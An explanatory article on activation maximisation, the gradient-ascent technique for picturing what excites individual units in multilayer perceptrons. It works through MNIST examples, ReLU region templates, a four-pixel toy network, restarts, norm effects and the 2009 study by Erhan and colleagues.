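# What gradient-ascent images reveal about the features of deep multilayer perceptrons

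## What is a gradient-ascent image of a unit?

A neural network is a program built from many small units, each of which takes in numbers, combines them and passes one number on. A gradient-ascent image is an attempt to picture what makes a single unit respond. A researcher chooses a unit, starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels in the direction that raises the unit's response. The final image is the *optimised image* for that unit. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues proposed the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) and named it *activation maximisation*.

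*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a precedent for the idea in neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. They could only try the images they had. In an artificial network every connection strength is known, so a program can calculate which change to an image would raise a unit's response, and nobody has to guess the right stimulus in advance.

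### Multilayer perceptrons and MNIST

The simplest deep networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which the units form successive layers and every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. Ng, in *Sparse autoencoder*, a set of lecture notes, gives the computation of one layer in two lines, here with slightly simpler symbols:

z = Wa + b

a′ = f(z)

Here a is the list of numbers the previous layer outputs (for the first layer, the pixels). W is a table of weights with one row for each unit, and b holds one constant per unit, its bias. z contains a weighted sum for each unit, and f is a nonlinear function applied to each sum separately. Without f, the whole network would reduce to a single weighted sum, however many layers it had. A unit's *activation* is the number it outputs, which is its entry in a′. Layers between the pixels and the output are called hidden layers.

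Ng uses the sigmoid for f, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Another common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a small ReLU layer without biases. One of its units has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and the previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which is positive, so the unit outputs 0.666. Another unit has a weighted sum of about −3, so it outputs zero.

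Much of the work on MLPs and their units uses MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28×28 pixels, which the network receives as a row of 784 numbers. The output layer has ten units, one for each digit, and the network's answer is the digit whose unit has the highest value. The task is easy by current standards. In *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, an example from the scikit-learn software library, an MLP with one hidden layer of 40 units classifies 95.3% of new images correctly after eight passes through its training images.

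An MLP's wiring does not depend on which pixels are neighbours. This is its main difference from a convolutional network, the type used in much of the research on image classifiers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so the image's layout is built into its wiring.

### The search, step by step

Write h(x) for the response of the chosen unit to an image x. Write ‖x‖ for the norm of the image: the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, which for a digit is roughly a measure of how much ink it contains. Activation maximisation looks for

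x* = argmax h(x) subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

The aim is to find the image that produces the unit's highest response among all images with norm ρ. For most units no formula gives this image, so Erhan and colleagues search for it by gradient ascent.

1. Fill an image with random values. For MNIST they drew each pixel independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Run the image through the network and compute the gradient of h. This is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which h would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
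3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: x ← x + ε∇h(x), where ε is the step size.
4. Rescale the whole image so that its norm is ρ again. They set ρ to the average norm of the images in the dataset.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when h no longer rises by much. Nguyen and colleagues also mention stopping after a set number of steps, or once the response passes a chosen threshold.

The search can end on a local maximum, an image that no small change improves even though a better image exists. A researcher can check for this by repeating the search from different random images, called *restarts*. Step 4 controls only the norm, so individual pixels can go below 0 or above 1, values that no MNIST image contains. Erhan and colleagues got worse results when they tried keeping the pixels within that range, and they argued that a filter-like picture need not be a valid input.

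The search uses the same calculus as training, but it adjusts the image instead of the weights, which stay as training left them. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) makes this point about its own version of the method. An optimised image describes a unit in one particular trained network. If the same design is trained again from different random weights, "unit 17" will generally be a different unit with a different image.

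h can measure either the unit's output or the weighted sum plus bias, before the nonlinearity. Erhan and colleagues use the word "activation" for the weighted sum plus bias. The choice matters in practice for ReLU units. If the weighted sum is well below zero for the starting image, the unit outputs zero, and still does after any tiny change to the pixels. The gradient of the output is then zero, so gradient ascent can't change the image. Maximizing the weighted sum instead avoids this problem, and increasing the weighted sum never reduces the output.

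Output units raise a similar problem. A classifier usually converts its raw class scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the probability of "goose" can rise just because the scores of all other classes fell. Simonyan and colleagues, who worked with convolutional networks, therefore maximised the raw score. When they maximised the probability instead, the images were less visually prominent. The quantity h can also combine the activations of many units. *SALVE* (2025) runs the same kind of search on a learned combination, again starting from random noise.

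### Why the first layer is a special case

A unit in the first hidden layer reads the pixels directly. If w is its list of 784 weights, its weighted sum is

h(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b

The gradient of this expression is w, whatever the image. So every step pushes in the same direction, and practically every random start leads to the same place. The destination follows from school geometry. The product w·x equals ‖w‖‖x‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the image. Both norms are fixed, so the product is largest when the angle is zero, which means

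x* = ρw/‖w‖

with a weighted sum of ρ‖w‖ + b. The optimised image is just the unit's own weights, scaled to norm ρ. Feucht and Bau's little unit can serve as a check. Its input of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 has a norm of about 0.75 and produced 0.67. The best input with that norm is proportional to the weights, about 0.24, −0.01 and 0.71, and it produces 0.80.

Gradient ascent is unnecessary for such a unit. We can arrange its 784 weights in a 28×28 square and look at them, as a scikit-learn example does with its hidden units. The resulting *weight image* also gives some information about training. According to the example, weights without visible structure may belong to inputs the network never used, and longer training would make the images much smoother.

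The image of a first-layer unit also depends on the constraint placed on the input. McCormick (2014) points out that without any limit, the best input has every component at plus or minus infinity, depending on the sign of the weight. If each pixel may take any value from 0 to 1 and the norm is free, the best image is fully bright where the weight is positive and black where it is negative. This looks quite different from the weight image, because a weight of 0.001 counts as much as a weight of 3. Simonyan and colleagues replace the fixed norm with a penalty and maximise h(x) − λ‖x‖². For a first-layer unit this gives w/(2λ), which is the weight image again.

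Even here, where the maximum is exact, one image leaves out much of how the unit responds. A first-layer unit responds identically to any two images with the same value of w·x, so the picture can change in 783 independent directions without affecting the unit. *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* argues more generally that a best stimulus, being a single image, carries little information about the range of inputs that produce the same response.

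Only units in the first hidden layer have weights that can be displayed directly as an image of the input. In a University of Washington course, for example, students train an MLP on MNIST with two hidden layers of 16 units each. Each unit in the first hidden layer has 784 weights, one for each pixel. A unit in the second hidden layer has 16 weights, which correspond to the units in the first layer rather than to pixels. Relating such a unit to the pixels requires accounting for the nonlinearity between the layers, and gradient ascent is one way to do that.

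### Gradient maps and top dataset images

Activation maximisation is easy to confuse with a *gradient map*, also called a saliency map, because both use the same derivative. Simonyan and colleagues describe both methods. To make a gradient map, they compute the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels of one real photograph and display the size of each entry. This takes a single backward pass through the network and leaves the photograph unchanged. The gradient gives a linear approximation of the network near that photograph, so the map shows where small changes would affect the score most, and it differs from one photograph to another.

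Gradient ascent produces an optimised image by starting from random noise and following a long series of gradients, each computed at a slightly different picture. A gradient map is a single gradient computed at one photograph. For the weighted sum of a first-layer unit, the two are nearly the same, because the gradient is the weight vector w at every input. For other units, they can look completely different. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also note in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that gradient maps can highlight influential regions of an image without revealing how the network represents those pixels from layer to layer.

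An alternative to building an image is to run the whole dataset through the network and list the real images that activate the unit most. These at least belong to the *training distribution*, the kind of input the network was trained on. Erhan and colleagues considered this option first and found it awkward, because one must decide how many images to keep and what they have in common. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch, which leaves unclear whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. They add that the customary nine top images may all show one type of input even when the unit responds to several, and that the most informative image may not be in the dataset at all.

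A free search over pixels is not limited to the images in a dataset, so it can also produce unnatural ones. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) says that activation maximisation takes less computation than searching a dataset, but warns that the space of possible images contains "fooling" inputs, which excite a unit without resembling anything natural. Many later versions of the method therefore add an *image prior*, a constraint or penalty that favours natural-looking results.

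### What "feature" means

People use optimised images to say which feature a unit detects, but they use the word "feature" inconsistently. The scikit-learn example calls the 784 pixels features. Nguyen and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace the confusion to a distinction that philosophers make between the vehicle of a representation, which is something inside the network, and its content, which is the property of the input that the vehicle stands for. Researchers use "feature" for both vehicles, such as units, and contents, such as curves.

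For a claim about units in an image classifier, four meanings matter most:

- whatever excites a given unit, whether or not anyone can describe it
- a concept that a person could name, such as a closed loop
- a direction across many units, that is, a fixed pattern of activation spread over a layer
- information that later layers use to produce the output

If the optimised image for a hidden unit in a digit classifier looks like a loop in the upper half of the frame, the image is direct evidence of what activates the unit, at least at extreme activations.

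The image is weaker evidence that the unit stands for the concept "loop". Such a unit would have to respond to loops of many shapes and not to other things. But in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe many *polysemantic* units, which respond to unrelated mixtures of inputs. They also found the concept of a feature surprisingly hard to define. If any function of the input counts, a mixture of cat and car is as good a feature as cat. If only properties that humans can understand count, the definition excludes real regularities that nobody has named yet. They lean towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit", and admit that this definition is slightly circular.

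The loop might also be spread thinly over twenty units, so that the image of any one unit might not show it. A unit is a direction with only one non-zero entry. Even a single direction may not be enough to represent a feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) explores whether some features of language models need several dimensions at once.

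A unit's gradient-ascent image does not show whether later layers use the unit. If all the connections leading out of the unit had weight zero, the network's answers would not depend on it, but its optimised image would be the same, because the search uses only the part of the network between the pixels and the unit. Real networks show milder versions of this. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites work on language models by Elazar and colleagues, who found that how accurately a simple classifier can read a property from a network's activations does not correlate with how important that property is for the task. The definition used by Barez and colleagues accordingly requires a feature's activation to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it.

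These differences matter because the same unit can meet one standard and fail another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes this argument about the claim that a unit has a single meaning, which researchers judge by at least five different criteria. The number of features in a layer also depends on the definition. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical network that sorts red and blue cubes and eggs. One reader finds two features in it, colour and shape, while another finds four, one for each kind of object. Both descriptions fit the network's behaviour.

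From here on, *feature* on its own means a property of the input that a unit, or a combination of units, responds to. We need separate evidence to claim that a person could name the property or that later layers use it.

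## What changes when the unit lies deeper in the network?

For a first-layer unit, the gradient is the same at every image. For a unit in the second hidden layer it depends on the image. Let first-layer unit j have weight image wⱼ and bias bⱼ, and let vⱼ be the weight that the second-layer unit gives to its output. The weighted sum of the second-layer unit, with its own bias c, is

u(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂ReLU(w₂·x + b₂) + … + c

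Take one term at a time. If wⱼ·x + bⱼ is positive, first-layer unit j is active, the ReLU changes nothing, and the gradient of the term is vⱼwⱼ. If it is negative, the unit is off and the gradient of the term is zero. Adding the terms gives

∇u(x) = the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the first-layer units that are active at x

Each step of the search adds a weighted sum of first-layer weight images to the picture. As the picture changes, first-layer units switch on or off, which adds their weight images to the sum or removes them.

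Erhan and colleagues used sigmoid units, which have no sharp switch. In the gradient, each weight image is multiplied by s(1 − s), where s is the output of its unit, so units with outputs near 0 or 1 contribute very little. If no first-layer unit is near those extremes, the gradient points roughly along the sum of all the vⱼwⱼ. Lee and colleagues had already produced nearly the same image in 2008 by adding up the weight images with the strongest connections to a unit.

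For ReLU units at any depth, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give the general formula. For a third-layer unit it is

∇u(x) = v M₂ W₂ M₁ W₁

where v is the unit's row of weights, W₁ and W₂ are the weight tables of the layers below, and M₁ and M₂ are masks that keep the rows of active units and turn the others into zeros. A route from a pixel to the unit counts only if every hidden unit along it is active.

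### One template per region

All images that switch on the same set of lower units form a *region* of image space. Inside a region the masks don't change, so the deep unit behaves like a first-layer unit with a fixed weight image, called its *template* for that region. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the regions are convex (the straight line between any two images in a region stays inside it) and that different regions almost always have different gradients.

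A deeper unit can have many templates. With N hidden units there are at most 2ᴺ regions, as Montúfar and colleagues note. For a second-layer unit above 16 first-layer units, as in the University of Washington exercise, the limit is 2¹⁶ = 65,536. With 784 pixels, practically any choice of weights reaches that limit, though real digits may fall in only a few of the regions. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) lists all three regions of a tiny network that solves the XOR problem (deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on). It calls a full list "wildly impractical" for networks of realistic size.

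Montúfar and colleagues instead sampled the templates of a real MLP. They trained a network with three hidden layers, of 1,000, 1,000 and 100 units, to sort photographs of faces into seven expressions. For a deep unit, they computed the template at every training face that activated it, grouped these templates into four clusters and displayed one from each. They took the differences among the four to show what variation the unit tolerates. They also constructed three different images that each drive one third-layer unit to an activation of exactly 2.5, and inferred that it responds to a wide-open mouth and open eyes regardless of eyebrow position, though three images are weak evidence for this. From each layer, they drew 20 units at random and displayed the four with the most varied templates, so a typical unit's templates may vary less.

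Within one region, the search moves toward that region's template, scaled to the chosen norm, as it would for a first-layer unit. If the scaled template lies in the same region, the search stops there. If the path crosses a border first, the template changes and so does the direction. The search can also stop on a border, if crossing it would switch on a lower unit that suppresses u. An optimised image inside a region is therefore a weighted sum of the weight images of the units it switches on. More than one image can meet this condition.

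### A network with four pixels

Take an image of four pixels, two hidden units and one second-layer unit:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1)

u = h₁ + h₂

The unit u responds if the left pair of pixels is bright enough, or the right pair, or both. There are four regions:

- Both hidden units off: u = 0 and the gradient is zero.
- Only h₁ on: u = x₁ + x₂ − 1, with template (1, 1, 0, 0).
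- Only h₂ on: u = x₃ + x₄ − 1, with template (0, 0, 1, 1).
- Both on: u = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2, with template (1, 1, 1, 1).

With the norm fixed at √2 (about 1.41), the search ends at (1, 1, 0, 0) when only h₁ is on, and u = 1 there. By symmetry, (0, 0, 1, 1) also gives u = 1. When both hidden units are on, the search ends at the uniform blend, where every pixel is 0.71. Each pair of pixels then sums to 1.41, so each hidden unit outputs 0.41 and u is 0.83. All three images are local maxima. The blend has the lowest u because spreading the fixed norm over four pixels makes each one dimmer, so each pair exceeds its threshold by less.

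At norm 2 the order reverses. The left pair alone becomes (1.41, 1.41, 0, 0) with u = 1.83, while the blend becomes (1, 1, 1, 1) with u = 2. For any norm ρ above 1, a single pair gives u = √2ρ − 1 and the blend gives u = 2ρ − 2. The two are equal at ρ = 1 + √2/2, about 1.71.

| Norm ρ | u for one pair alone | u for the blend | Best image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.27 | 0 | either pair |
| 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.83 | either pair |
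| 1.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 | tie |
| 2.00 | 1.83 | 2.00 | blend |
| 3.00 | 3.24 | 4.00 | blend |

The unit is the same in every row of the table. Somebody who works at norm 2 and finds the true maximum sees all four pixels lit, and may well conclude that the unit needs both pairs. The unit u′ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2) really does need more than one pair at full brightness. Its best image at norm 2 is also (1, 1, 1, 1), and its activation there is also 2, but (1, 1, 0, 0) gives 1 for u and 0 for u′. So a unit that responds to either pair can produce an image containing both, and distinguishing it from a unit like u′ takes a further test, such as deleting half the image.

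### The norm is part of the question

For a first-layer unit, a larger norm only makes the same image more intense. For a deeper unit, it can change what the image shows, because the biases set fixed thresholds and a more intense image exceeds more of them.

The effect was known before ReLU networks. *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields* (Berkes and Wiskott, 2006) studies model neurons whose response is a quadratic function of the pixels, g(x) = ½xᵀHx + f·x + c, where f lists the weights on single pixels and the matrix H contains the weights on products of two pixels. At a very small norm, the linear part dominates and the best image is proportional to f. At a very large norm, the quadratic part dominates and the best image is the leading eigenvector of H, which may look nothing like f. Berkes and Wiskott usually set the norm to the average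 norm of the inputs, as Erhan and colleagues did later.

The average norm of the data is a sensible default, but a small shift in that average can change which image is best. Suppose half the images in a four-pixel dataset have one pair of pixels lit, with norm 1.41, and half have all four lit, with norm 2. The average norm is then 1.71, exactly the point where the best image changes, so a slightly different mix of data would favor one image or the other. Berkes and Wiskott point out that fixing the contrast instead of the norm can also give a different optimum, because a striped pattern can then spread across the image without fading. It seems wise to repeat the search at several norms within the range of the real data and check whether the result holds.

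### What restarts find and miss

In the four-pixel network, the result depends on the starting image. At any norm above 1, a search with small steps never leaves the region it starts in. If both hidden units are off at the start, as they are for (1, −1, 0, 0), the gradient is zero and the search never moves. Maximising the weighted sum instead of the output solves this problem for a first-layer unit, but it doesn't help here because the gradient is blocked at the hidden units, one layer further down.

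If the starting pixels are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero and scaled to norm 2, about 51% of starts have both hidden units off and stay stuck. About 21% end at the left pair, 21% at the right pair and only 7% at the blend, which is the true maximum. Nine restarts would all miss it about half the time. But with positive starting pixels, like those of Erhan and colleagues, no start at norm 2 gets stuck, because at least one pair must sum to more than 1.

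Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, constructed functions with similar traps and showed that gradient ascent does not find their best image, which is plain white. One function uses leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of erasing them. Each pixel ranges from −1 (black) to 1 (white) and contributes 0.98 if white and 0.10 if black, but its contribution falls as it moves from black to the middle of the range. Gradient ascent therefore drives every pixel that starts out negative to black. With 784 such pixels, the function would have 2⁷⁸⁴ local maxima.

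Their remedy leaves the network's response unchanged but computes the gradient as if inactive units still passed on a small signal. On the class units of ResNet18, a convolutional network, this raised the average activation after 500 steps from about 300 to about 330, so ordinary gradient ascent had been stopping short. With the signal set far too high, the image for "poncho" filled with animal faces, so the altered gradient can itself add content to the image. In the four-pixel network, the altered gradient gets the stuck starts moving, but if the signal is small, a start with only the left pair on still ends near the left pair.

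When restarts disagree, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging the images, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all. Averaging can produce an image that doesn't activate the unit at all. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are both best images, but their mean is 0.5 everywhere, which makes u zero. Keeping only the image with the highest activation discards the others, and that image need not be the clearest. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) ran restarts on a model of human brain responses and found that, for a face-selective area, the most face-like image was not the one with the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing a representative image by eye, but the viewer's expectations can influence that choice, so it is safer to show the image from every restart with its activation.

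Agreement between restarts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a unit can respond to a whole family of images and still yield one picture. Nine restarts mostly agreed for the units that Erhan and colleagues tested, and Nguyen and colleagues describe such agreement as common. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the problem with models of two types of cell from the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to a striped patch only if the stripes fall in the right place, while a complex cell responds wherever they fall. The model complex cell responded slightly more to one position than to the others, as a real one would, although every position gave at least 80% of the maximum response. Four of six searches ended at that position, and the resulting picture was a single striped patch, the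 same as a simple cell produces.

Cadena and colleagues therefore optimise a batch of images together and reward the distance between the two most similar images. Rewarding the average distance would let the images gather in two opposite clumps. In one layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network, they could at least double the rewarded distance for all 256 units, and raise it a hundredfold for some, while keeping average activation above 90% of its original level. Units in a copy of the network with random weights tolerated much less variation.

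A similar search in *Feature Visualization* (2017), also on a convolutional network, corrected a misreading of one unit. A single image suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The varied images pointed to fur texture instead, and the real photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a fur-like texture. According to the article, optimizing for variety can itself add unrelated details, such as eyes, so each variant needs checking against real images.

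### Suppression and ordinary responses

A maximum shows what raises a unit's activation but may not show what lowers it. Suppose the small network also had a fifth pixel, x₅, and a hidden unit h₃ = ReLU(x₅) that enters u with weight −2. The search would drive x₅ to zero, where h₃ is off and its weight image drops out of the gradient. The finished picture would then be blank at that pixel, just as it would be if u didn't depend on x₅.

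Minimising u reveals the suppression, because the resulting image is nonzero only at x₅. This second search is pointless for a first-layer unit, whose minimum is the negative of the weight image, but it can reveal a new pattern for deeper units. Berkes and Wiskott computed such inhibitory images for their quadratic units and found that most had a clear structure. In a ReLU network, the search has to minimise the unit's weighted sum rather than its output, because the output cannot go below zero.

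Neuroscientists have recently begun to study which images produce the weakest responses in models of monkey neurons. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* pairs each neuron's most exciting synthetic image with a least exciting one. It finds that weak responses are most informative for neurons that respond in a graded way to most images. A ReLU unit that is usually off may not fit this description. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) scales 1.2 million photographs to the same norm, so that high contrast alone can't put a photograph at the top of the ranking. It then ranks them by predicted response and keeps those at the top and bottom.

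Most of the time, the unit's responses fall between the two extremes. Berkes and Wiskott suggest comparing the activation at the optimised image with the activations that real inputs produce. If the optimised image's activation is far outside the range for real inputs, the image may be artificial and put the unit in an unusual state, and other inputs may matter more to the unit's ordinary behaviour.

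### Using curvature to find harmless changes

Berkes and Wiskott also asked which changes to the best image barely affect the response. At an ordinary 784-pixel image, with the norm fixed, the response doesn't change to first order in 782 independent directions. But the best image is a maximum, where the response normally falls in every direction, so Berkes and Wiskott looked for the directions in which it falls most slowly.

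Start at the maximum x⁺ and choose a direction w of length 1 at right angles to it. Moving in a straight line would change the norm, so the walk follows a great circle:

x(α) = cos α · x⁺ + sin α · ρw

At α = 0 the slope of the response g is zero, and its second derivative is

ρ²wᵀHw − ∇g(x⁺)·x⁺

where H is now the table of second derivatives of g at x⁺ (for a quadratic unit, the same H as before). The final term comes from the curvature of the sphere and is equal for all directions, so only wᵀHw matters for the ranking. The flattest direction is the leading eigenvector of H restricted to directions at right angles to x⁺. Berkes and Wiskott then walked along each such direction until the response fell below 80% of the maximum, or the angle reached 90 degrees, and watched how the image changed.

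One of their units, trained on patches of natural images, kept 99.6% of its maximum response after a 90-degree walk that shifted the stripes in its preferred image sideways. The response fell below 80% at 55 degrees along a walk that rotated the stripes. Every function has a flattest direction, even a meaningless one, so they compared the curvatures with those of 50,000 random quadratic functions matched for the mean and variance of their output. By that test, 28% of the directions were unusually flat, and 46 of the 50 units had at least three such directions.

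*Algorithm details for visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* extends the procedure to other networks by calculating H numerically at the optimised image. The companion page, *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*, applies it to a unit whose best image is a striped patch. Moving along the unit's flattest directions shifts, rotates and rescales the patch. Moving along the steepest direction rotates the patch's edges against each other, which suggests that the unit is sensitive to parallel edges. Units with random weights sometimes had similar striped best images, but their flat directions were disordered, so the best image alone would not have distinguished them from the trained unit.

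Those networks had smooth nonlinearities. In a ReLU network, u is linear inside each region, so H is zero there and the ranking disappears. For example, starting from the blend at norm 2, u = 4cos α − 2 for small angles α in every direction, so curvature can't distinguish the directions. On longer walks, however, u varies greatly with direction. On the way from the blend to the left pair, u never falls below 82% of its maximum, and it is back at 91% on arrival. On a walk that brightens x₁ and darkens x₂, u drops below 80% at 26 degrees and reaches zero at 60.

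*Explaining Explanations* (2020) and *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025), which use second derivatives for other purposes, both replace the ReLU with a smooth stand-in called softplus during the analysis and keep the trained weights:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

A larger β gives a sharper bend, closer to a true ReLU. For the four-pixel blend, β = 1 gives a second derivative of −1.35 towards the left pair and −2.92 for the trade between x₁ and x₂, which is the right order. With β = 10, both are −4.00 to two decimals. A smaller β therefore makes the neighbouring region easier to detect, but it also noticeably changes the network. For ReLU units, it is worth trying several values of β and then taking the long walks through the original network to check whether the flat directions are real.

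## What did the first images of deep fully connected networks show?

Using gradients to search for an input is older than deep learning. In *Inversion of multilayer nets*, Linden and Kindermann (1989) chose a target output and adjusted the input until the network came close to producing it. They noted that the result depends on the starting point. Nobody knew an efficient way to train fully connected networks with many layers until 2006, when Hinton and colleagues showed that it helps to train the layers one after another on unlabelled data before using labels. Researchers call this first stage *unsupervised pre-training*. Papers on such networks often included pictures of the first-layer weights, but rarely of anything higher up. Erhan and colleagues wanted a method that could picture any unit in any layer, which led to their 2009 report.

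### Two networks that learned without labels

The report covers two kinds of network, each with three hidden layers:

- A *deep belief net* is a stack of simple probability models, called restricted Boltzmann machines. Each one learns which patterns are common in the layer below, and the finished stack can generate new images.
- A *stacked denoising autoencoder* learns by repairing damage. Each layer gets a corrupted copy of its input, here with a random subset of the values overwritten by zeros and ones, and learns to reconstruct the original.

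Both differ from an ordinary MLP mainly in how they learn. After training, an image can pass up through either network as it would through an MLP, so activation maximisation needs no changes.

One dataset had 2.5 million digits, made by randomly distorting MNIST images, and the other had 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12×12 pixels. All the MNIST results in the report come from networks that had only unsupervised training, because one of the methods being compared can't be used on a deep belief net after training with labels. The labels still had some indirect influence, because Erhan and colleagues chose settings such as the number of units and the learning rates by how well the network classified digits after further training with labels.

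### Pseudo-digits, gratings and corners

For each unit in the second and third layers, Erhan and colleagues ran gradient ascent from nine random starting images and kept the result with the highest activation. The third-layer images for MNIST were more complex than the first-layer weights, and some looked like "pseudo-digits". For the natural image patches, the deep belief net's second-layer images showed gratings, and the autoencoder's second- and third-layer images included corners. Erhan and colleagues compared some units to the complex cells of the visual cortex, although a single optimised image can't distinguish complex cells from simple ones.

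The researchers were most surprised by the agreement among restarts. Most of the nine searches ended at roughly the same pattern, with similar activations, but the researchers had expected the response of a third-layer unit to have many separate peaks. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or the units of these particular networks tend to have one dominant peak.

The choice of starting images may also have helped. Each pixel started at a random value between 0 and 1, so every start was a noisy version of the same mid-grey image. For two such images, the average product of matching pixels is 1/4 and the average squared pixel is 1/3, so the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.75 and the angle is about 41 degrees. Two images of noise centred on zero would be about 90 degrees apart. All nine searches therefore began in the same part of image space and could have missed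 a peak elsewhere.

### Does an image excite only its own unit?

An optimised image describes its unit poorly if it excites all the other units just as much. To check for this, Erhan and colleagues fed each optimised image back into the network and recorded every unit's output. They put the results in a square table, with one row for each image and one column for each unit. They then normalised the columns, to remove the effect of units that respond to very many patterns, and displayed the table as a picture. The diagonal, which contains each unit's response to its own image, stood out strongly.

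Part of this result was bound to happen, because all the images have the same norm and each unit's image comes from a search for the input that maximises the unit's response at that norm. If the search succeeds, the diagonal entry is the largest in its column even for an unselective unit. The gap between the diagonal entry and the others in its column is the informative part, but the normalisation can hide it.

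Suppose unit A outputs 0.90 for its own image and 0.10 for each of two others, while unit B outputs 0.99 for its own image and 0.95 for each of the others. B is hardly selective at all. There are at least two ways to normalise these numbers:

| | Own image | Each other image |
|---|---|---|
| A, divided by the column's total | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| B, divided by the column's total | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| A, minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation | 1.41 | −0.71 |
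| B, minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation | 1.41 | −0.71 |

Only the first formula preserves the difference between the units. Erhan and colleagues describe the step only as normalising "across columns", which fits either formula. The check is still useful because it would have exposed a set of units that all share one best image. But it used no real digits, so it doesn't measure how selective the units are on ordinary inputs.

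### Two other ways to picture the same units

Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximisation with two other methods on 36 second-layer units of the deep belief net trained on MNIST and 144 of the one trained on natural image patches.

The first alternative, also new in their report, uses the deep belief net's ability to generate images. To picture a second-layer unit, they fixed its value at 1 and let the network run:

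1. Draw random on/off values for the first-layer units, with probabilities that depend on the current second layer.
2. Draw new values for the second layer in the same way from the first, but keep the chosen unit at 1.
3. Repeat these two steps, and after every 100 rounds generate an image from the current state of the first layer.

The images show what the network tends to produce when the unit is on. For natural patches, the samples for each unit were mostly versions of one pattern. For MNIST, the samples for each unit seemed to form one or two groups, and the average of the samples looked like a digit or like two digits on top of each other.

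The optimised images of the same units looked more like parts of images. Bayes' rule helps to explain the difference:

P(on | x) = P(x | on) · P(on) / P(x)

Sampling tends to produce images that are common when the unit is on, which are those with a high P(x | on). Activation maximisation seeks, roughly, the image with the highest P(on | x), so it also favours images that are rare in general. Suppose one image makes up 10% of the samples when the unit is on and 5% of all samples, while for another image the figures are 1% and 0.1%. Sampling with the unit on will produce the first image ten times as often. But the second is five times as likely to switch the unit on, because it is ten times as common when the unit is on as it is overall, and the first is only twice as common. Erhan and colleagues show that the two methods agree if nearly all samples with the unit on are close to a single image,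 and they say it is easy to see how nonlinearities could break that assumption.

They suggest that the part-like images may describe a unit more accurately, since a complete sample also reflects all the other units that were on at the time. That seems right, at least for a question about one unit, but the samples are much more likely to resemble real data. The viewer has to work out which real inputs would contain the pattern in an optimised image, or what the samples in a row have in common.

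The second alternative was the older method of Lee and colleagues, which adds up the first-layer weight images with the strongest connections to the unit. Erhan and colleagues used the top 100, a number they chose by eye. The sums seemed to contain only parts of what activation maximisation found, and they were less sharp. The sum ignores the nonlinearity, so these differences are expected if the nonlinearity matters. The method also has no rule for how many weight images to include, and leaving out the weaker connections can produce a misleading picture.

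Many of the pictures from the three methods shared some elements, which mildly supports all three. Erhan and colleagues preferred activation maximisation because its results looked more interesting, but admitted they had no objective measure for comparing the methods. A sharp, interesting picture may show what a unit does less accurately than a dull one.

### Where the method ran into trouble

One problem the report acknowledges is that a network's first layer can be a misleading guide to its quality. When trained on natural patches, the autoencoder's first layer learned the small striped edge detectors that researchers expect from such data. The deep belief net's first layer did not, and Erhan and colleagues might have dismissed the network as a bad model on that basis. Yet its second layer produced a mixture of edge detectors and gratings. Erhan and colleagues concluded that "appearances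 can be deceiving". They added that restricted Boltzmann machines can learn the expected edge detectors under other training settings, but that those settings never gave the lowest reconstruction error in their experiments. The images therefore depend partly on choices such as the learning rate, even when the data and the type of network stay the same.

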